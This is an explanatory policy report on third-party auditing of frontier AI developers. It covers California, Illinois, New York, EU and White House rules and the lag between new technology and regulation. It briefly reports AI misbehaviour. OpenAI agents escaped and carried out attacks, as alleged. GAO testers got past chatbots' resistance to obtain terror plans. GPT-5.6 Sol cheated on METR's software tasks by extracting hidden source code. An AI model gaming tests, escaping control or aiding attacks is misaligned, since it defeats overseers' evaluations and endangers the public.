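Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and the first contracts, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

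Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. On 8 October the three dismissed employees published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers. They said their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking up (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

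OpenAI's research leaders gave a very different account on 9 October. They said that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said that they were finalising contracts with outside assessors (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

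Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and may have good reasons not to publish the details. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four groups OpenAI signed in November.

Whoever is right, the dispute matters for audits because auditors learn a lot from staff who volunteer information. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with METR, and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, will probably tell the next evaluator less. Written rules on what staff can tell an embedded evaluator would protect both sides. OpenAI's approved list is one such rule, though it protects the company better than the evaluator.

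### Which remedies the evidence supports

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to use evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, keep full control of what they write, and get the same access as the company's own safety staff. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't give the auditor a reason to write a better one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors could easily find out that bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many relied on the ratings anyway.

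Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between an evaluator and the company it examines, or require an auditor to step aside after some years. OpenAI's protocols include them. Some evidence supports rotating auditors. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), studied nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before or when the factory paid. But Gujarat's old system limited how many years in a row an auditor could serve the same plant, and its reports were still mostly false. Strict cooling-off rules are also hard to apply in a field this small, since many of the people who can test a frontier model learned how at a company that makes one.

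With pooled payment, companies contribute to a common fund and somebody else uses it to pay the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, proposes that companies and governments both contribute to the fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The sums are manageable. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each paid $3 million a year, the fund would have $18 million, more than METR received in 2024.

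A public body could instead license auditors, assign them to companies and repeat some of their work. Governments could also carry out the most sensitive tests themselves.

| Remedy | What the Gujarat experiment found | Use in AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts | Did not test it | METR and some others |
| Cooling-off or rotation | A limit on consecutive years had not prevented false reports | Part of OpenAI's protocols |
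| Pooled payment | Part of the package that worked | Proposed; Anthropic supports it |
| Assignment by somebody else | Part of the package that worked | Companies choose their own evaluators |
| Repeat checks | Part of the package that worked | Proposed for an oversight body |
| More government inspection | Little effect when the extra visits were random | Voluntary government testing |

The Gujarat experiment therefore best supports using pooled payment, assignment and repeat checks together. Pooled payment alone would probably disappoint, because an AI company can also influence its auditor in ways that don't involve money. METR goes further than a pool would by taking no money from the companies, but it still needs their permission to enter, their computing and, for some reports, their consent to publish the evidence.

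Stein and colleagues base their case for government testing on their nine systems, which they scored for possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies were more involved where these scores were high, as in nuclear cybersecurity, and private auditors did most of the work on radio equipment and company accounts. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that require access to a model's internals or involve dangerous information, such as those for biological weapons. Private auditors would check governance and security and run simpler tests, under public supervision.

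Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes what governments have done in nine industries and does not measure which of these systems work. But their argument about secrecy is convincing. A government agency with security clearances can hold a list of dangerous questions that nobody would want to give to six competing private firms. The agency would need perhaps hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union, and the FDA's food inspections show the risk of a legislature assigning duties without funding the people to carry them out. A government may also want its national companies to win, and then it wouldn't be an impartial tester either.

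Copying the Gujarat system for closed models would raise other difficulties. A second engineer can repeat an emission reading. A second team could also re-measure a model's refusal rate if the developer kept the exact version, but no instrument can measure whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, with 473 plants and many audit firms, no factory could predict who would come or do much to win them over. Five or six AI developers would share a handful of qualified teams, so each company would soon know all the teams, and one team would see the secrets of several competitors.

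The factories also had to let the auditor in, and the regulator could punish them for what she found. Under the contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, the companies chose the evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and no outside body decides what happens if a report is bad.

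## The audit rules adopted so far

In early December 2026, no American law in force required developers of frontier models to undergo an outside audit. Illinois will require one from 2028. California has written rules for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. The European Union does not require yearly audits of AI models, but its officials can demand access to a model and test it themselves.

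### California's safety plans

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, the 2025 law whose incident reports did not cover the Hugging Face breach, puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and take in more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with every new frontier model. Each must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. These summaries are exempt from the public records law. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

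The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk, and the report on each model must state how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

According to the Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and others, officials risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, so the law makes companies disclose evidence that later rules can be based on. This is a sensible start, but the law is much stronger on disclosure than on checking. Two people who worked on the study have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which the law regulates.

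SB 53 also covers only a few kinds of disaster. It counts a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not with ordinary explosives. In spring 2026 GAO staff secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini by asking for help with an attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that two models suggested a vehicle bomb and two a drone attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. Outside experts judged the plans workable. The testers got past some resistance from all four models. Four tests are too few to compare the companies, but they revealed a danger that an auditor checking only SB 53's list of risks could ignore.

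### Rules for auditors nobody has to hire

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry and, from 2029, bans unregistered people from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, each audit report must include the scope, the results with supporting documents, repairs for any deficiencies, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and the audit's limitations. Auditors must keep their records for ten years. They can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company within the past 12 months.

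The rules are weaker for people moving the other way, from auditor to company. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the official digests of successive drafts, shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars them only during the audit, so they could join the company as soon as it ends.

The definition of a covered audit is also narrow, including only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Apollo's study of whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developer probably does not qualify, so Apollo would not have to register to do it. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the digest mentions no duty to send it to the state.

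SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate some of them as independent verification organisations after assessing their technical skill, methods and independence. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. The agency can suspend a verifier for conflicts of interest, misstatements or poor cybersecurity. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

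The ban on result-based payment removes the most obvious way to get a dishonest audit. But companies can still pick their auditors, which was the problem with factory audits in Gujarat, so a company that dislikes a verifier's report can hire another verifier the next year. The law also states that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California.

### What Newsom's experts recommended

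On 18 September, after the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom signed executive order N-9-26. The order moved up the deadlines in both laws, to May 2027 for the verifiers' criteria and December 2027 for the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. It also asked for advice on tougher measures, including auditors stationed inside AI companies and a "kill switch" to shut down a dangerous model. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits.

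The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. The state prepared it with four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The report proposed that the state set baseline safety standards and license verifiers to test companies against them, throughout training and after release. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, verifiers would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. Under the contracts OpenAI signed the same week, the company can remove confidential information from published reports, and no regulator has a right to the full version.

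CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals:

- the state should consider assigning verifiers to companies, instead of letting companies hire them;
- companies should report critical incidents within 48 hours, not 15 days;
- whistleblower protection should extend to contractors and former employees;
- developers should disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state should be able to limit the use of AI to design AI;
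- a surcharge on auditors' fees should help to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

Having the state assign auditors is probably the most valuable item on the list, since it was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. The surcharge looks like a mistake because it would make audits more expensive. That matters little for audits the law requires, but it would discourage companies from buying any beyond the minimum.

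Under the shutdown proposal, officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the company could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards. The state could easily check that a company had shut down a public service, but it would be much harder to confirm that the company had stopped every internal copy, as OpenAI's late discovery of one more checkpoint in July suggests.

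None of this is binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois has the only American law that requires frontier developers to undergo audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*.

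This makes the Illinois audit a compliance review, which a developer can pass easily if its framework promises little. The law requires the framework to address catastrophic risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, but a framework can address all of these without setting demanding standards.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the Act also has rules on access, record-keeping and publication. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the bill's wording. The same article describes a Virginia law that requires a legislative commission to study licensing for auditors. The study could lead to a bill in 2027.

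Illinois requires faster incident reports than California. A developer has 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger, to notify both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). However, the Act's definitions closely follow those in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A breach like the one at Hugging Face, with no deaths or injuries, would therefore probably not count as a critical incident in Illinois either.

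New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53, does not require audits. Large developers must publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Financial regulators routinely examine companies, so the office could become an inspectorate if the state gives it the staff and the powers.

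### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has separate chapters for risky uses of AI, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

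The Act does not require an independent audit of these models. Developers may show compliance by signing a code of practice, which commits them to having independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risks unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers could use the second exception often. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

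The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A cyberattack by a developer's own agents seems to fall under the five-day rule. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers could argue at length over whether that exemption covers an unreleased research model.

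The European Commission has stronger powers than any of the American laws provide. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, so nobody yet knows how often the Commission will use them.

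### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is one page long. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to get into systems in unintended ways.
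2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The board committee is a useful idea, because directors can overrule a manager who wants to launch on schedule. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee should do about a serious finding, or require the company to publish the reports or show them to the government. According to the accord, though, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

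Congress had not done so by early December. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the two other proposals for a new regulator in the Commerce Department were still pending. An older bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data or weights on request, and a company that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

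Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. FedScoop reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. It also reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO test and wants Congress to act, is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee. Trump could still veto a bill, and his administration has opposed licensing.

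### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Who is covered | Is an audit compulsory? | Who may audit | What is examined | Guaranteed access | Who sees the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Largest developers | No | Anyone the company invites | Company describes its own practices | None | No audit report; the company publishes its framework and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
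| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | AI auditors | No | Registered auditors; designated verifiers are optional | Controls needed to comply with state law | None | The audited company | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largest developers | Yes, yearly from 2028 | An independent third party | Compliance with the company's own framework | Some, under the Act's rules | Some publication required | Civil penalties |
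| New York RAISE Act | Largest developers | No | Not specified | Company describes its own practices | None for auditors | No audit report; the state receives incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Compliance and systemic risks | API, source code and other technical means | Mainly the Commission | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
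| White House Accord | Six companies | Promised, not compulsory | Not specified | The company's internal controls | None | A committee of the board | None |

### What they borrow from product safety

Almost every instrument includes some form of hazard plan. California, New York and Illinois each require a written framework, as the FDA requires a written food safety plan, and the EU's code requires something similar. The FDA can reject a food company's plan that ignores an obvious hazard, whereas the state laws mostly list the subjects a framework must cover and let the company set the limits. The accord has companies monitor hazards but does not give officials access to the records.

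Inspection is less common. SB 53 leaves it out, and Illinois assigns it to a private auditor, as supermarkets do with their suppliers. The accord's signatories also promise to use outside auditors or evaluators, but nobody can force them to. The EU reserves inspection for the Commission when documents are not enough. AB 1405 and SB 813 include none of the three parts because they regulate the inspectors rather than the product. They could still matter a great deal if California later makes audits compulsory, since a registry of auditors takes time to build.

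The three state laws and the EU require incident reports for harm after release, but only the EU has a recall power, which lets the Commission order a model off the market. California would gain a recall power for emergencies if the legislature adopted the expert group's plan. None of these instruments requires approval before a general-purpose model is released, but the MONITOR Act would.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

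New York City began enforcing the first law of this kind in July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the result and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

For tools that select or reject people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

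impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool passes 50 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

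Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Outsiders can't tell which of the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Employers also had a reason not to publish, because a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant to sue, while publishing nothing risked a small fine.

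For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked in or around these audits. They found that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025 the state comptroller's office reviewed how the city had enforced the law. The city's consumer department had checked 32 employers and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same employers. The staff also placed test calls to the city's helpline about the hiring tools, and three-quarters never reached the right department. The consumer department had been waiting for complaints from job applicants, who usually have no way of knowing that a program rejected them.

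### Audits of online platforms in Europe

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is much tougher than the New York City law. The platform must give auditors access to its data and premises, publish their report, and explain how it will fix any failure. An auditor can't be paid by result, sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Fines can reach 6 per cent of turnover.

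Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, so compulsory audits do happen when the law makes clear whom it covers and the fines are large. The quality of the audits is harder to judge, because the Act uses broad terms such as "reasonable" and "effective", and the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. An auditor who accepts those benchmarks is doing much the same as the Illinois auditor, who checks a developer against the developer's own framework. Large accounting firms did much of the work, and some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

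The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, in December 2025. It had opened that investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. In this case, the best known, a regulator with its own investigators found the breach. A single case can't settle whether the audits are useful, and platforms may have fixed other problems because they expected an audit.

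The AI laws avoid New York City's worst mistake, because a company can't plausibly claim not to know that its revenue exceeds $500 million. But their standards are still vague. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that measure what assessors want them to are still very hard to build, and that people still disagree about which risks matter most.

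### Audits as a legal shield

Critics worry that companies will buy audits to use in court, and early drafts of SB 813 justified that worry. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a version under which a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified the model. An injured person would have had to overcome that presumption even if the developer had paid a lenient certifier.

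Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the enacted law, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Lawyers writing on Mondaq still advise developers that a voluntary audit may give them some protection. But an audit could also hurt a company in court, because the report has to list deficiencies and an injured person could ask why the company didn't fix them. A company that expects this may avoid an audit or ask for a narrow scope. A compulsory audit with a fixed scope would remove both options.

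### Promises without a supervisor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims for AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. The accord does not change this, and no agency checks whether the signatories keep their commitments.

Defenders of the accord can argue that it got results quickly. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements with outside assessors support its commitments under the accord. But the accord's effect is hard to separate from other pressures on the company, including its chief executive's earlier pledge and the public reaction to the breach.

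A public promise can also have legal force without a supervisor if breaking it misleads customers. In mid-November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled while the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The court may not agree. If the state wins, AI companies will have a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones.

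### One standard or fifty

The Trump administration and much of the industry argue that state laws will make compliance complicated for developers. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. A month earlier he had called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws, but it can't repeal them.

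The state laws conflict little so far. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement in California, New York and Illinois nearly identical. It also notes that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard built up from state laws, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Illinois also bars its cities from making AI rules. Where the states differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest requirement. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit.

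Audits could cause more trouble, because two states might demand different tests of the same model or reject each other's auditors. SB 813 addresses this by directing California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. Cost is a fairer objection for small companies than for large ones. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called audits costly and the auditing industry young in a letter about AB 1405, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Brundage and colleagues give a rough price of $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest assurance level. At that price, a yearly audit would cost a company at the Illinois threshold about 0.1 per cent of its revenue.

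## How far policymaking lags behind the technology

Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law in July 2026, but the law does not require audits until January 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced their current models several times. This delay is part of the policy lag, the time from a change in technology until rules addressing it take effect.

Policy lag differs from approval delay, which is the time a regulator takes to decide on one product under existing rules, such as the FDA's ten-month target for a new drug. During an approval delay, the drug is not yet on the market, and some patients may miss a useful treatment. During a policy lag, the product is usually on sale and nobody has special powers to deal with its dangers. An agency can have short approval delays and long policy lags. The FDA aims to review many software devices within 90 days, but the law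 that let it approve changes in advance came five years after its software pilot began.

A rule that requires approval before sale can make companies wait for regulators, instead of leaving new products unregulated until lawmakers catch up. Since 1938, American companies have had to submit each new drug to the FDA before selling it, so Congress doesn't need to pass a new law when chemists invent a new kind of drug. The United States has no such rule for AI models, so dealing with a new kind of danger may require a new law.

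### Collingridge's dilemma and Marchant's pacing problem

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the best-known difficulty in regulating new technology. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that society can easily change a technology in its early stages but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", because people have built their businesses and habits around the technology. In 2020 a government could have restricted chatbots with almost no disruption, but few officials could have said what to restrict. Doing the same in 2026 would disrupt hospitals, banks and millions of office workers.

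Collingridge also suggested remedies, which people quote less often. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes. He thought many small units were safer to depend on than a few very large ones. For example, a hospital that can switch between two AI models would lose much less if a regulator withdrew one of them.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes what he and others call the pacing problem. In the abstract of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules.

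One of Marchant's examples in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is the US law on ozone pollution. The law required the Environmental Protection Agency to update its ozone standard periodically, but Congress tied the deadlines for cleaning up the air to the old standard and made no allowance for the update.

Legislators would face Collingridge's dilemma even if they worked very fast, because they would still lack information, and they would face the pacing problem even if everyone knew the harms. Faster procedures therefore don't help a government that doesn't know what to require, and more research doesn't help one that can't pass a bill.

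*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that over forty years, environmental and safety rules usually caught up with the technology. Governments made carmakers clean up their cars, though only after millions of dirty ones had been sold. Estimated yearly deaths in the United States from coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Regulators did well when the harm came through a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, even if the technology was new. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where a few competent organisations could build in several layers of protection.

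Policymakers did worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with broad capabilities that are hard to define. General-purpose AI presents all three problems. It is easier to regulate in one respect, because only a few companies can train a frontier model. According to the article, catching up late counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

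### Six stages of delay

The table below splits policy lag into stages for three AI laws or pairs of laws and one food rule, because a single figure would not show how long each stage took.

| Stage | EU AI Act | Illinois audits | California rules for AI auditors | US food tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem seen | Expert guidelines, 2019 | Altman proposes audits to the Senate, May 2023 | Same | Officials first blame the wrong food for an outbreak, 2008 |
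| Bill proposed | April 2021 | 2025–26 session | February 2025 | 2008 |
| Law passed | Mid-2024 | July 2026 | September 2026 | January 2011 |
| Standards written | Code for general-purpose models, July 2025; standards for high-risk uses late | None; each company writes its own framework | Criteria for verifiers due May 2027 | Final rule, November 2022 |
| Duty in force | General-purpose models, August 2025; high-risk uses, December 2027 and August 2028 | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2026, then postponed |
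| First enforcement | General-purpose models, possible since August 2026 | Not before 2028 | Not before 2029 | Not before July 2028 |

The starting dates are partly subjective, because someone had usually worried about the problem earlier. Tutt, for example, proposed a regulator for algorithms in 2016.

The EU took five years and four months from the first draft of its AI Act until officials could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. But the 2021 draft had no chapter on such models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers had duties within 32 months of that release and faced enforcement within 44.

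The rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, have taken longer. The EU took more than three years to pass them, and companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026, or a year later if the AI was part of a product such as a medical device. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The National Law Review reports that the postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

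Food tracing took longer still. In 2008 US officials warned people not to eat certain tomatoes during a *Salmonella* outbreak and later found that peppers were a major source. The 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act required the FDA to propose better record-keeping for high-risk foods within two years. The agency missed the deadline by more than seven years and acted only after an advocacy group sued. Its final rule requires businesses to record lot codes for foods such as leafy greens and soft cheese, and to give the FDA the records within 24 hours of a request. Companies had until January 2026 to comply, but the FDA decided to give them another 30 months, and Congress told it not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028.

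That will be seventeen and a half years after the law passed. The postponement also meant the FDA could not enforce the rule when contaminated lettuce made thousands of Americans ill in the summer of 2026. Better records might have helped officials trace the contamination sooner, though they would not have prevented it.

In both the EU and the American food case, much of the delay came after the legislature had voted. Someone still has to write the technical details, and the companies that must follow them have good and sometimes bad reasons to ask for more time.

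### Laws that waited for a disaster

Most of the main American food and drug laws passed only after a disaster or scandal, but in each case somebody had proposed reform beforehand.

| Law | What prompted it | What existed already |
|---|---|---|
| 1906: purity and labelling of food and drugs | Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago meat plants, and other exposés | Food and drug bills since 1879 |
| 1938: safety review before a drug goes on sale | More than 100 deaths from a poisonous medicine in 1937 | A bill in Congress since 1933 |
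| 1962: proof that a drug works | Birth defects caused by thalidomide | Senate hearings on the industry since 1959 |
| 1976: classes and review for medical devices | Injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device | An expert committee's plan from 1970 |
| 2011: hazard plans for most food makers | Contaminated spinach, peanuts and other foods | A Senate bill of the same name in 2008 |

The disasters increased support for legislation more than they contributed ideas to it. Congress had failed for more than four years to agree on a bill, then passed the 1938 law within nine months of the poisonings. This suggests that legislators can move quickly if the drafting is done and the public is angry.

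The drug laws best addressed the most recent disaster. The Senate hearings that began in 1959 were mostly about drug prices, but the law passed in 1962, after thalidomide, was mostly about safety and proof of effectiveness.

AI has now had its own scandal, the Hugging Face breach, though no deaths were reported. California's governor ordered tougher proposals within ten weeks. Congress had produced bills but no law by early December, almost five months after the attack. That is not yet slow by the standard of the 1938 food and drug law, but food and drugs hardly changed while Congress debated how to regulate them.

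### The speed of AI, measured in task length

METR, the non-profit evaluator that helped to investigate the breach, has the best-known measure of that speed. It has people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a job that takes a programmer two hours, even if the model finishes it in ten minutes.

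*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reached 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of

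2^(*T*/*d*)

The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months is a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings, so the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time is 5.6 months at the low end of that range and 3.5 months at the high end.

In 2025, METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months.

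Illinois left 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit duty. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. If the trend holds, a 16-hour horizon that doubles every seven months will grow about 6 times in 18 months, to tasks of about 95 hours, or less than two and a half working weeks. With a four-month doubling time, it will grow about 23 times, to about 360 hours, or nine working weeks.

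These projections are uncertain because METR can find a model's limit only with tasks that the model fails, and by spring it was running out of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR regards its measurements above that length as unreliable.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates the model's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating is treated. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24, which is as much as the horizon would grow in 18 months at the faster rate.

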